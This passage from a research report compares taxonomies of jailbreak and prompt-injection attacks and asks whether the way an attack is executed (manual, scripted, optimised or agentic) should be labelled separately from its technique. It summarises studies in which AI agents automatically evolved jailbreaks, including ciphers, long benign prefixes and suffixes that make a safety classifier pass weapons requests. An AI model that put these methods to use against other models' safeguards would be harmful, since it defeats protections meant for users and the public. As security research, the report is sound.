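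The controller keeps the candidates varied by sorting them into a grid by length and diversity and keeping only the best one in each cell. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler controller and doubt that the choice has a large effect. Nothing restricts what Gemini writes, but the controller follows the same rules throughout, so the attack is still optimised.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to rewrite the attack program. The agent can edit one file, which contains the entire program: the prompt templates, the mix of techniques, the choice of targets and the order of operations. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, runs each version for five minutes and scores it. Three language models from different companies judge the replies, and an attack counts as successful if at least two of them classify it that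 way. Success makes up 60% of the score. Variety, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets make up 10% each.

Before each cycle, the agent reads the previous results, forms a hypothesis about why the score changed, and edits the program to test it. The edit stays if it improves on the previous score, and otherwise the program reverts. Selection therefore follows a fixed rule even in this system, while the agent decides what to propose and how to revise its approach.

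Gautam and colleagues tested the value of that freedom by running the agent against GPT-4.1 under three sets of permissions, for 30 cycles each.

| What the agent could change | Average success rate, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Numerical settings, plus new technique templates | 64% |
| The whole attack program | 79% |

In the first arm, an agent adjusts the settings of someone else's procedure, which is close to optimised mode. The large gap between this arm and the last combines two effects. With full permissions, the agent changed the search, for example by directing different techniques at different harm categories. It also invented eight ways of building prompts by combining the techniques it had started with. The experiment shows that freedom to rewrite the program helped against this target, but not how much of the gap would remain if every arm had used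 the same techniques.

The agent's choice of techniques also depended on the target. Against four moderately resistant models, 90% of its successes came from role-play, misleading examples and hypothetical framing, all of which were in the starting program. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques stalled at success rates of 1–2%. The agent then developed two others, a cipher taught through examples and a long series of harmless questions and answers placed before the request. These produced 97% of the successes in that run.

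The two runs together cost about $116 in API fees and took 15.4 hours. The published totals work out to about 7 cents per success against the moderately resistant models and about 29 cents per success against the two harder ones. In both runs, the judges accounted for more than half of the spending.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that works from a library of more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. The user describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent then chooses an attack, adds transforms and scorers, writes a Python script that combines them, runs it and reports the results. There are more than 20,000 ways to pair one attack with one transform, although many would make no sense because a few of the attacks are meant for image classifiers and similar systems. The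 agent can recommend where to start, for example by suggesting gradual escalation for a model that resists single messages.

A user can also run the same catalogue without the agent, from the command line or from their own code. A tester could therefore separate execution from technique by keeping the attack and the transforms fixed and changing only who assembles them.

### How red-teaming software divides the work

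Software developers can reuse the code that rewrites text and the code that sends it if they keep the two separate. PyRIT's *Architecture* lists prompts, attacks, converters, targets and scoring as its main components and compares them to Lego bricks. An "attack" manages the exchange with the target, and another page of PyRIT's documentation shows that it takes the converters, the scoring and the attacking model as separate settings. The same Base64 converter can therefore serve a single message or a long search. PyRIT also keeps its prompt generators in a separate module from the attacks that conduct single-turn and multi-turn exchanges, which resembles the division between finding a text and running it.

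PyRIT's division between converters and attacks does not quite match the division between technique and execution. A converter can implement any technique that fits into one message. Gradual escalation needs several messages, so PyRIT implements it as an attack, alongside search procedures such as PAIR and TAP. Older PyRIT documentation called the attack component an "orchestrator" and described it as the part that "executes an attack technique".

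Dheekonda and colleagues, whose company offers a competing product, describe two similar tools. NVIDIA's garak has probe modules for different vulnerabilities, detectors that analyse the replies, and harnesses that run the tests. Promptfoo takes its instructions from a configuration file, and its "strategies" include both encodings and search programs.

Dreadnode's library also mixes execution with technique. Its list of attacks includes search procedures such as TAP, but also "Humor Bypass" and "Persona Hijack", which are techniques. Its list of transforms includes role-play, another technique. Dreadnode's software charts success for every combination of attack and transform, so only part of the chart compares execution with technique. TAP with a Base64 transform belongs to that part, but a persona attack with a role-play transform pairs two techniques.

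### Texts found in one way and run in another

Suppose someone runs Greedy Coordinate Gradient on an open model, obtains a suffix, and pastes it into the shop's chatbot. This attack needs two labels, because an optimiser *found* the text and a person *ran* it as a fixed text. Calling the attack manual would be misleading, since the person did not write the text or make any decisions in response to the chatbot. "Optimised" describes where the text came from, but the shop receives only one message. A limit on the number of messages per customer would do nothing, because the 256,000 queries went to the open model.

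The overnight attack on the shop also needs two labels, because the man found the auditor story by hand and the second attacker's program ran variations of it. In his own attack, the man found and used the story in the same four messages, so one label covers both steps.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly between the search that finds it and later use. AutoRISE's harder run ended with a fixed set of 200 prompts, each of which had succeeded once during the search against GPT-5.4 or o4-mini. When Gautam and colleagues sent the whole set again, the prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 26.8% against o4-mini. They attribute the poor repeatability to randomness in the models' replies. Selection makes the drop larger, because some of the prompts that were kept had succeeded by luck.

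*Agent Hacks Agents* separates finding an attack from running it. An AI agent first searches for weaknesses and records why each attack worked. The researchers then freeze its findings and allow one attack on each new case, with no retries or feedback. They count the queries used in discovery separately from success in use. Removing a component that audits the findings lowered success on new cases by 17.78 percentage points, but almost none of this damage was visible during discovery, where success fell only from 74.00% to 72.46%.

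Attacks also differ in what the search stage passes to the stage that runs the attack. If it passes on a finished text, the attacker only has to send it. *Agent Hacks Agents* produces explanations, so an AI agent still has to write an attack for each case. Yuan and colleagues pass on a whole program. In their system, GPT-5 designs complete attack systems, tests several in each generation and keeps the best. The best design then runs as a fixed workflow, which can query a target and revise its prompts according to the replies. Claudini, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a related project, applies a similar research loop to the kind of suffix that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces.

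| Attack | How the attacker found it | How the attacker ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor story, typed | Manual | Manual, in the same messages |
| Auditor story, overnight | Manual | Scripted |
| Suffix pasted into a chat | Optimised | Fixed text, by hand |
| AutoRISE's 200 prompts | Agentic | Fixed texts, scripted |
| Findings of *Agent Hacks Agents* | Agentic | One newly written attempt per case, without feedback |
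| Workflow designed by GPT-5 | Agentic | Optimised |

An attack by a person using a toolkit is harder to classify. Howard and Longstaff's 1998 rule would classify it by the most sophisticated tool involved. In an example that Dheekonda and colleagues give, the user asks Dreadnode's agent for a TAP attack on a named model, with a stated goal and five iterations. The agent writes and runs the script, as a programmer would, so the rule would classify the attack as agentic, even though the user chose the attack and TAP's fixed procedure determined the messages.

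It is more useful to classify an attack by who made the decisions, which makes this case an optimised attack that an agent set up. The older rule would also call an attack agentic if someone had a coding assistant write a simple sending script. An attack is agentic if the user gives the agent only a goal and lets it change attacks as results come in. A person who applies one PyRIT converter at a time and reads each reply before choosing the next is still working manually, with better tools.

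Campaigns often combine modes. An attacker might discover by hand that the shop's chatbot obeys users who claim to be auditors, refine that story with a search program, and then send the best version to forty other shops. No single mode label describes the whole campaign. Howard and Longstaff distinguish an attack from an incident, which is a group of related attacks, while Mirkovic and Reiher label each phase separately. Either approach works here, with the initial discovery labelled manual, the refinement optimised and the sending scripted.

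A single phase can also combine manual and automated steps. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people wrote the attacks and software checked whether they had succeeded. This is still manual under the definition, because people decided what to try next, but the contestants got faster and more reliable feedback than an ordinary user would.

### Two axes, and only a partial order

Execution needs two axes, one for finding the attack and one for running it, whenever an attacker saves something from the first stage to use in the second. The four modes describe the finding stage well. In the running stage, the most important distinction is whether the attack changes in response to the target. If it does, the same modes apply again. If it doesn't, a person pasting a text and a program sending it differ mainly in speed and volume, which belong under budget. "Execution mode" can remain a single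 entry for attacks that are found and run in the same stage.

The modes can be ordered by how much the person delegates. A script sends the attempts, an optimiser also chooses the next attempt, and an agent can choose the method. Howard and Longstaff saw a similar order in some of their tools, from the simple user command to more sophisticated tools that contain the simpler ones.

Other properties do not follow that order. Manual attacks are more adaptive than scripted ones because a person, unlike a script, adjusts to a refusal. AutoRISE involves more delegation than gradient search but needs less access to the target. Query counts and success do not rise steadily either. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, the agent used between 28 and 100 discovery queries in each setting, a tiny fraction of what Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses for one suffix. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the contestants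 collectively outperformed the search program on a shared set of scenarios, although there were more than 500 contestants. A mode's place in the order, from one to four, is therefore not a reliable measure of danger.

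## How published taxonomies combine the two

Published taxonomies rarely treat execution as a separate axis. Some make it their main division, some list execution methods among techniques, and some put automated attacks in their own category. The broadest evidence comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who compared their own scheme with each of the 1,488 categories in the 44 schemes they reviewed. By their count, 779 categories at least partly describe how the attack text is constructed. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attack's channel, goal, search method or required access.

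### What the 44-scheme comparison measures

Damianakis and Psounis mark a scheme as mixing in another axis when some of its categories depend on that axis. Their main table covers 29 of the schemes. Of these, 21 mix in the goal, 20 mix in delivery, and 12 mix in the search method, which is Damianakis and Psounis's closest equivalent to execution mode. Four schemes have no marks.

The marks cover two different designs. One is a single list that contains both "role-play" and "gradient search", so an attack can belong in two places, as the shop's overnight attack did under "false pretext" and "automated attack". The other design avoids this problem by using separate axes, and an annotator gives each attack a value on every axis. Rao and colleagues use this second design, with one label for technique and another for intent, but their scheme is still marked as mixing in the goal. HiddenLayer's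 APE taxonomy has the same mark, although it keeps goals in a separate layer.

The comparison measures how far each scheme is from a taxonomy of construction alone, which is what Damianakis and Psounis built. They are defending their own scheme, and they say that anyone who proposes an axis should show readers that other schemes lack it. They also placed the categories and checked the placements themselves. The 709 categories outside their scheme are not necessarily mistakes, since a taxonomy of what attackers want needs categories for goals.

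The 779 categories do not all describe technique alone. One earlier scheme has a category for adversarial suffixes computed by an optimiser. Damianakis and Psounis count it as construction and note that it also depends on the search method. The same string typed by a person would fall outside the category as defined.

The four unmarked schemes show that a taxonomy can list techniques alone, but they are narrow. One lists forty ways to persuade a model, and another sorts single messages by form and meaning. Neither records who or what produced the message.

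### Standards and industry frameworks

NIST's 2025 taxonomy organises attacks by the attacker's objective and the capability the attack requires. The objectives are to break a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The capabilities range from sending queries to controlling the training data or the model. With this arrangement, someone writing a threat model can ignore attacks that need a capability no plausible attacker has.

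In Damianakis and Psounis's inventory of NIST's categories, three describe how the attacker produces the prompt: manual methods, optimisation-based attacks and automated red teaming with a model. Others describe technique, including role-play, prefix injection and special encodings. A role-play prompt written by a person fits both "manual methods" and "role-play". If a model wrote the same prompt, only the first label would change. Anyone who counts attacks by category has to decide whether to record one label or both.

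MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its August 2026 release groups techniques under tactics, as does MITRE's older framework for conventional cyberattacks. In that older framework, a tactic is what the attacker wants to accomplish at one stage, such as gaining access or extracting data. The catalogue is useful for recording an incident from beginning to end. One case study describes how researchers from the security company PromptArmor used Slack's AI assistant to extract data from private channels.

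ATLAS uses "technique" much more broadly than this report does, to cover nearly any action an attacker takes. The description of a single entry, "LLM Jailbreak", lists role-play, fiction, instruction override and gradual escalation as strategies, and also covers algorithmic generation of jailbreaks. A separate entry, "LLM Prompt Crafting", covers how attackers prepare their prompts. An incident report that cites only the jailbreak entry therefore does not specify what the text did to the model or how the attacker produced it.

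OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has ranked prompt injection the top risk for applications built on language models in every edition of its list since 2023. The 2026 entry, dated 4 August, describes an injection by its delivery surface, its propagation and its encoding. The surface may be direct input, retrieved content, a tool's output, the connection to a tool or the system's persistent memory. Developers can use this list of surfaces directly, because they have to decide which inputs to distrust.

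Propagation describes what the injected text causes after it arrives. It is separate from execution even though its values include attacks that copy themselves from one agent to another, since a person could write a self-copying message by hand. The OWASP entry has no category for execution, which comes up only in an example where the attacker uses a model's fine-tuning interface to get the information that a gradient search needs.

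HiddenLayer has done the most to separate different kinds of label. *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) describes a revision of the company's scheme, published on 17 June. The scheme already separated tactics and techniques from objectives, but its list of nine objectives was muddled. The list included data leakage, jailbreaks, toxic output and evasion of input or output filters, although Lu points out that evading a filter is usually a step towards some other goal.

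The revised scheme lists three broad impacts: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each contains specific objectives. Under availability, for example, an attacker may want to stop the service, slow it down, run up the operator's bill or exhaust the model's context. The scheme subdivides only the objective of producing prohibited content, into types such as phishing and extremist material.

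Lu justifies the separation on the grounds that a defender can observe the prompt and the system's behaviour but must infer the goal from them. The same words can also serve many goals. An order to ignore previous instructions might be meant to expose the system prompt or to trigger an unauthorised tool call, which need different mitigations.

Both arguments also apply to execution. A single prompt doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, since either could produce the same role-play text. A log of timings and repeated attempts might show which, but that evidence lies outside the prompt. APE nevertheless has no separate layer for execution. It includes "algorithmic attacks" among its techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis class that entry partly as a search method. The missing layer may matter little for detection, because a string from a gradient search often looks unlike ordinary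 writing. It matters more when a language model does the searching and produces fluent prose.

### Execution as the main division

Some academic schemes sort attacks by execution before technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Yi and colleagues (2024) divide attacks by access and by whether they are manual or optimised, and Chu and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-designed prompts from those produced by optimisation.

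In a review of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) first separate single-turn from multi-turn attacks and then, according to Damianakis and Psounis, divide the single-turn attacks into manual, optimisation-based, generation-based and implicit ones. This division helps researchers choose attacks for an experiment because it indicates what each one takes to produce. A researcher can copy a manual prompt from a list, but may need the model's weights and many hours of computation to produce an optimised suffix.

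The review's example of a manual attack is a persona prompt, and its example of an optimisation-based attack is the suffix that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) produces. These examples differ in technique as well as execution. As long as people write the personas and optimisers generate the meaningless strings, "manual" and "optimised" also work as rough labels for technique. They stop working as such once programs such as PAIR generate fluent personas.

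The "implicit" class overlaps with the manual class even without such programs. It covers ciphers, translations and requests split into pieces, all of which are techniques, so a person who types a request in a simple cipher has carried out an attack that is both manual and implicit.

A survey of prompt injection against AI agents by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also sorts attacks by how the attacker generates the payload. Its categories include manual templates, generation by a language model, gradient search and genetic search, plus one technique, structural encoding. Damianakis and Psounis object that most hand-written attacks fall under "manual template". A bare order to ignore earlier instructions then shares a category with an appeal to authority, although they affect the model differently.

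### Execution methods in a list of techniques

Xu and colleagues (2026) classify jailbreaks under seven types, according to the dominant mechanism of each attack. As Damianakis and Psounis read the list, it draws on at least four axes:

| Type | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Log-probability-based | Search method and access |
| LLM-based | Search method |
| Template-based | Search method |
| Shuffle-based | Technique |
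| Multi-round-based | Arrangement of turns |
| Flaw-based | Failure mode in the model |
| Strategy-based | Technique |

Suppose an attacking model conducts a conversation that gradually escalates towards a prohibited request. The attack is "LLM-based" because a model writes the messages and "multi-round-based" because it escalates over several turns. If the model also flatters its target, "strategy-based" fits too. Xu and colleagues avoid triple counting by choosing the dominant mechanism, but there is no common scale for comparing who writes the messages with how many there are, so the choice depends on what an annotator finds most notable.

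The MLCommons taxonomy of single-turn jailbreaks mixes the axes at a finer level. It separates ordinary paraphrases from paraphrases made to transfer from one model to another. Damianakis and Psounis interpret this as a difference in how the attacker produced them. On that reading, two identical sentences could have different labels, and an annotator could not choose the right label from the text alone.

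This mixture also appears in a study of people who attack language models by hand. Inie and colleagues (2025) list strategies that include fiction, persuasion and encodings, but also regenerating the response, starting a fresh conversation and trying many ideas at random. The last three are ways to search, and a person can combine any of them with any piece of fiction, just as a program can.

### Automated attacks in a category of their own

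Giarrusso and colleagues collected attacks from 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Of the 1,364 resulting conversations, 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled them with seven families of techniques and allowed several labels per conversation. They added two categories, one for conversations that used no technique and one called "Automatic Attacks", which they describe as an "orthogonal dimension".

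Their labelling rule doesn't treat execution as a separate axis. When a conversation relied mainly on a string that an optimiser had found, they labelled it as an automatic attack instead of assigning it to a technique family. If execution were a separate axis, the conversation would also have received a technique label. "Lexical Techniques", in the obfuscation family, would fit because it covers short phrases or tokens that trigger unsafe behaviour, including ones that an optimiser generated.

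Automatic attacks had the highest success rate of any category:

| Category | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning, the most successful technique family | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

This is weak evidence that automation helps. The students had no time to run an optimiser, so they could only paste in other researchers' published strings by hand. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 23.5% runs from about 14% to 37%, even assuming the conversations are independent. Conversations that used only lexical techniques succeeded slightly more often, in 12 of 41 cases. The two labels can apply to the same kind of string, so we can learn little about either technique or execution by comparing them.

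Leaving execution out of the technique families suits the taxonomy's purpose, which is to help detectors recognise jailbreaks from the text of a conversation. This doesn't require information about how the attacker found the wording. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether the taxonomy improved detection on 91 successful attacks. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it.

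The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Organised by | Where execution appears | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Objective and capability | Three categories of prompt production | Threat modelling |
| MITRE ATLAS, August 2026 | Tactic, then technique | Prompt crafting, and the description of jailbreaks | Recording incidents |
| OWASP, August 2026 | Surface, propagation and encoding | One example | Securing applications |
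| APE, June 2026 | Tactic and technique, with separate objectives | "Algorithmic attacks", a technique | Red teaming and detection |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | Turns, then a mixed list | The main division of single-turn attacks | Choosing attacks to test guardrails |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism | Three of seven types | Surveying jailbreak research |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Mechanism | A category outside the families | Labelling conversations |
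| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | Type of attack, with a separate matrix | A sixth category beside the attack types | Auditing benchmarks |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction | Excluded | Describing attack texts |

### *Talk is (Not) Cheap* and the GCG rule

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sets execution aside on a much larger scale. It draws on 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026, taken from a database that Promptfoo maintains. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 6,366 attack mentions from 863 of them. The researchers then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attack groups.

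Merging the names was laborious because they are inconsistent. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and another automated method, AutoDAN, under 11 names in 259. The researchers had to curate more than 50 clusters of name variants by hand. They also needed rules to keep specific methods such as GCG from being merged into general terms such as "gradient-based".

The resulting taxonomy has 507 leaves, its most specific entries. Of these, 430 are types of attack, in five categories such as jailbreaking and prompt injection. The other 77 are methods for generating attacks:

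| Generation method | Leaves |
|---|---|
| A language model as attacker | 36 |
| Gradient-based search | 26 |
| Black-box optimisation | 6 |
| Sampling and fuzzing (trying many altered inputs) | 4 |
| Manual or with a person in the loop | 3 |
| Text-to-image and retrieval-based methods | 2 |

Generation methods make up 15% of the leaves but about 40% of the classified mentions, and they appear in 606 papers. Only three of the 77 leaves are manual. This probably reflects how researchers name attacks more than how attackers work. A new search algorithm gets a name, but a person who types a new role-play usually names the role-play, so automated attacks tend to appear in the literature under their execution and manual ones under their technique.

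*Talk is (Not) Cheap* also places every leaf of its taxonomy in a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The matrix has no column for generation methods, so it classifies each one by its output. GCG goes under obfuscation because it produces strings that get past input filters. The taxonomy still lists GCG as a gradient search, so the method keeps both labels, an advantage the other mixed schemes lack.

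The rule works well for GCG, whose output is always much the same kind of string, but less well for methods that can produce any kind of text. PAIR goes under persuasion, but the language model inside it could just as easily write a fictional scene or disguise a request. An agent may also change techniques mid-run, as AutoRISE's agent did when it switched to a cipher against the more resistant models. Since no single technique label fits such a method, it makes more sense to label each attack text.

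Another difficulty is double counting. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* records GCG and "adversarial suffix" as separate groups because it treats one as a method and the other as its product, and says this prevents double counting. That is true in the taxonomy, where the two have different roles. But the matrix places both under obfuscation aimed at bypassing safety training, so a count of attack groups in that cell includes both the search method and the suffixes it produces.

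The taxonomy also treats generation as a sixth category beside the five types of attack, rather than as a property of every attack. A reader can look up gradient search methods or role-play, but not which role-play attacks came from a search. Identifying those would require an execution label on each attack record.

### How well people agree on the matrix

The two experts who classified attacks for *Talk is (Not) Cheap* chose the same matrix cell for 86.1% of attacks but the same leaf for only 70.4% (a kappa of 0.70). In 18 of their 34 disagreements about leaves, both leaves mapped to the same cell. Usually one expert had accepted Gemini's proposed classification and the other wanted a more specific leaf.

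In the remaining 16 disagreements, the experts put the attack in different cells. In nine of these, they agreed on the target and differed only on the technique. The two language models, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern, agreeing on the target for 94.5% of their 200 attacks but on the complete cell for only 80.5%. An attack's target seems easier to agree on than its technique, at least with these definitions.

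These figures support using the matrix for broad counts. They don't show whether annotators can identify execution, because the matrix has no label for it.

### Are the axes independent?

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* calls its taxonomy and its matrix "independent" of each other, a claim that does not extend to the rows and columns within the matrix. The two classifications are logically independent but not statistically independent, because the researchers assigned 333 leaves, about two thirds of the total, to technique columns directly from the taxonomy's structure. For those leaves, the position in the taxonomy determines the column in the matrix, but not the row.

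The rows and columns are also strongly related, most clearly in the column for indirect injection. Of its 49 leaves, 45 are in the row for hijacking systems and tools, and the other four are in the row for service disruption. If target and technique were statistically independent, the hijacking row would contain between six and seven of the 49, because it contains 68 of all 507 leaves.

| Target | Indirect injection leaves | Expected if independent |
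|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 0 | 36.4 |
| System and tool hijacking | 45 | 6.6 |
| Information exfiltration | 0 | 3.4 |
| Service disruption | 4 | 2.6 |

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* says the concentration arises because instructions hidden in outside data are most useful when the model can act on them with tools. This explanation of indirect injection is plausible, and it would produce a real association between channel and goal.

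But part of the pattern comes from listing indirect injection, a delivery channel, as a technique. The auditor story hidden in a web page belongs in two columns, and *Talk is (Not) Cheap* attributes the empty cell for indirect injection and safety training to such combined attacks.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* calls the empty cell for stealing information a gap in the literature, but its own audit of benchmarks places InjecAgent and AgentDojo in that cell. InjecAgent alone pairs 32 data-stealing attacks with 17 user tasks. The attacks evidently exist, but the taxonomy's leaves for indirect injection are in other cells. An agent that sends private files to an attacker has both leaked information and misused a tool, and the experts disagreed about one such case, in which documents were extracted from a retrieval system. If the taxonomy had a separate axis for the channel, the story in the web page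 would keep its persuasion label, and an empty cell would be better evidence of a gap in research.

### Three attacks under four schemes

The table applies the published definitions to three attacks on the shop's chatbot, all meant to obtain a customer's address. In the first, a person types the auditor story. In the second, PAIR rewrites the same story in response to refusals until it works. In the third, a person pastes in a suffix that GCG found on an open model. Where an attack fits two labels, the table gives both.

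| Scheme | Auditor story, typed | Auditor story, refined by PAIR | Suffix from GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | Manual | Generation-based | Optimisation-based |
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy-based | LLM-based or strategy-based | Log-probability-based |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Persuasion | Persuasion or automatic attack | Automatic attack or lexical technique |
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, taxonomy | Deceptive manipulation | Deceptive manipulation, and PAIR as a method | Adversarial suffix, and GCG as a method |
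| *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, matrix | Persuasion | Persuasion | Obfuscation |

Wang, Ji and colleagues classify the two versions of the auditor story separately, although the model reads the same lie in both. Xu and colleagues may or may not separate them, depending on whether an annotator considers the lie or its author dominant. The matrix in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* groups them together, but the paper's taxonomy can count the second version twice, once for the story and once for PAIR.

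These choices change the totals for each category. Suppose a log contains 100 examples of each attack. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, strategy-based attacks could make up from a third to two thirds of the log. In the matrix, persuasion accounts for two thirds. Wang, Ji and colleagues' scheme divides the log into three equal groups and has no label for persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis would label 200 of the texts as social engineering, and their labels would not show that a program had refined half of them.

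## Whether execution changes success when technique is held fixed

A separate label for execution is most useful if the same technique succeeds more often in one mode than in another. A direct test would run one technique in several modes, with the same number of attempts in each. Few studies come close to this, and the largest of them analysed records of people who chose for themselves how to attack.

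### The Crucible study

Mulla and colleagues studied 400 days of activity on Crucible, during which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, a model has instructions to keep a string of characters secret, and the attacker wins by extracting it. In others, the attacker must make the model output an exact phrase or misuse a database. Most challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, which are much weaker than the models of 2026.

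The researchers inferred from the logs who had used automation. They grouped each person's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They used simple rules for the clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. The researchers labelled another 159 sessions themselves and trained a classifier on the results. They then had Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o review the sessions the classifier had flagged, and counted a session as automated if either model classified it that way. This produced 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. The published account is not quite consistent, since GPT-4o alone flagged 881.

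Mulla and colleagues then asked whether each person eventually solved each challenge they tried, across 6,627 person-challenge pairs.

| How the person attacked the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With automation and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

They conclude from this that whether an attack is automated is "a more meaningful predictor of success than specific attack techniques". Only one of their figures compares automated and manual execution of the same techniques. Techniques that people usually carry out by hand, such as creative prompt injection, had a success rate 37.1 percentage points higher when automated.

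That figure appears in a single sentence. The paper does not list the techniques, explain how the researchers assigned attempts to them, or give the number of people in the comparison. It also does not publish a test of how well technique and execution each predict success. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and offers automated red-teaming software, so their employer benefits if readers believe that automation works. But the paper publishes success rates for every challenge, which are enough to check one alternative explanation.

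### Reweighting the manual success rate

Perhaps people automated their attacks on the easier challenges. The challenges certainly differ in difficulty, as a selection shows.

| Challenge | People | Share using automation | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| bear4 | 492 | 8% | 84% | 95% |
| puppeteer3 | 336 | 10% | 52% | 72% |
| brig1 | 311 | 5% | 4% | 6% |
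| probe | 107 | 5% | 17% | 80% |
| deeptweak | 33 | 48% | 0% | 56% |
| popcorn | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |

To remove this difference, take the manual success rate on each challenge and weight it by that challenge's share of the automated pairs:

reweighted manual rate = Σ (*a*_c / *A*) × *m*_c

Here *a*_c is the number of automated pairs on challenge *c*, *A* is the total number of automated pairs, and *m*_c is the manual success rate on that challenge. The result estimates how often manual attackers would have succeeded if they had tried the same mix of challenges as the automated ones. It is about 48%, almost the same as the original 47.6%, so the mix of challenges does not explain the gap.

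The close match is partly luck. Automated attackers favoured some easy challenges, such as bear4, but they also favoured popcorn and deeptweak, which nobody solved purely by hand. Only about four people tried popcorn without automation, and only about 17 tried deeptweak that way, so the 0% manual success rates for these two challenges are unreliable. If both are excluded, the reweighted manual rate is about 54% and the automated rate about 71%, which narrows the gap from 22 points to 17.

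Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But on more than half of them, fewer than ten people used it, so the differences on individual challenges are weak evidence.

### What remains confounded

Automated and manual sessions differ far more in the number of attempts than in the mix of challenges. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These appear to be averages per person and challenge, which would imply about 214,200 attempts overall, almost exactly the study's total. If the automated figure were an average per session, 868 sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice that total. People who used automation therefore made about 59 times as many attempts at each challenge.

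On those figures, manual attackers solved one challenge for every 17 attempts, and attackers with automation solved one for every 680. Which group does better therefore depends on whether we count people or attempts. The figures per attempt don't show that manual attacks are better, since a person who makes hundreds of attempts is often stuck on something hard. Making many attempts can also produce a high success rate without any improvement in the attack, just as trying 300 versions of the auditor story is more likely to succeed than trying four.

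The labels make this problem worse because they depend on request volume, which was the classifier's most important feature and was also used in the initial rules. A script that succeeded on its fifth request would have counted as manual. The comparison between automated and manual attacks is therefore partly a comparison between long and short sessions.

People also chose whether to automate, and those who did were probably more skilled and more determined, which makes automation look more effective than it is. The median user made only 18 attempts in total, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Someone who tries a challenge three times and leaves counts as a manual failure, whereas anyone who writes an attack program already has some commitment to the challenge.

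Easy solves have the opposite effect. The median successful manual attack took 1.5 minutes, and someone who has already succeeded has no reason to automate the attack. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that automation is more likely on hard challenges. Since the two biases act in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, we can't say whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the reported one.

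The speed figures also need care. Mulla and colleagues say that manual attacks were 5.2 times faster in the median case, but the medians they report, 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 for automated ones, differ by a factor of 7.7. They also give a manual solving time of 167 minutes for popcorn, although their table shows no manual solves for it. Some people may have solved popcorn by hand but also run a program, so their success counted as automated. More than half of the automated pairs were mixed in this way.

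Technique varied too. One automated attack on popcorn changed the database syntax, table names and surrounding explanation over 614 attempts before one worked. A person who gave up after eight attempts would have tried only a few of these variations, so the two attackers would have ended up with different techniques even if they had started with the same one.

Comparisons of published attacks have a similar weakness. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) tested Llama 2, an older Meta model, with prompts that people had shared online and with three automated methods. The human prompts succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for GCG, 3.0% for TAP and 0.0% for AutoDAN. The automated methods had both the highest and the lowest success rates, and each produces a different kind of text.

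### Changing the search while holding more fixed

*Claudini* (2026) comes much closer to changing execution alone. It compares only optimised suffixes of the kind that GCG produces, and it fixes the suffix length and the computing power available for each attack. The researchers asked AI agents to improve the algorithm within these limits. An agent read the code and results of more than 30 existing methods, wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

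In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make the model classify requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as safe. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the methods produced by two separate runs of the agent succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The technique, access and computing budget were the same, so the difference comes from the search.

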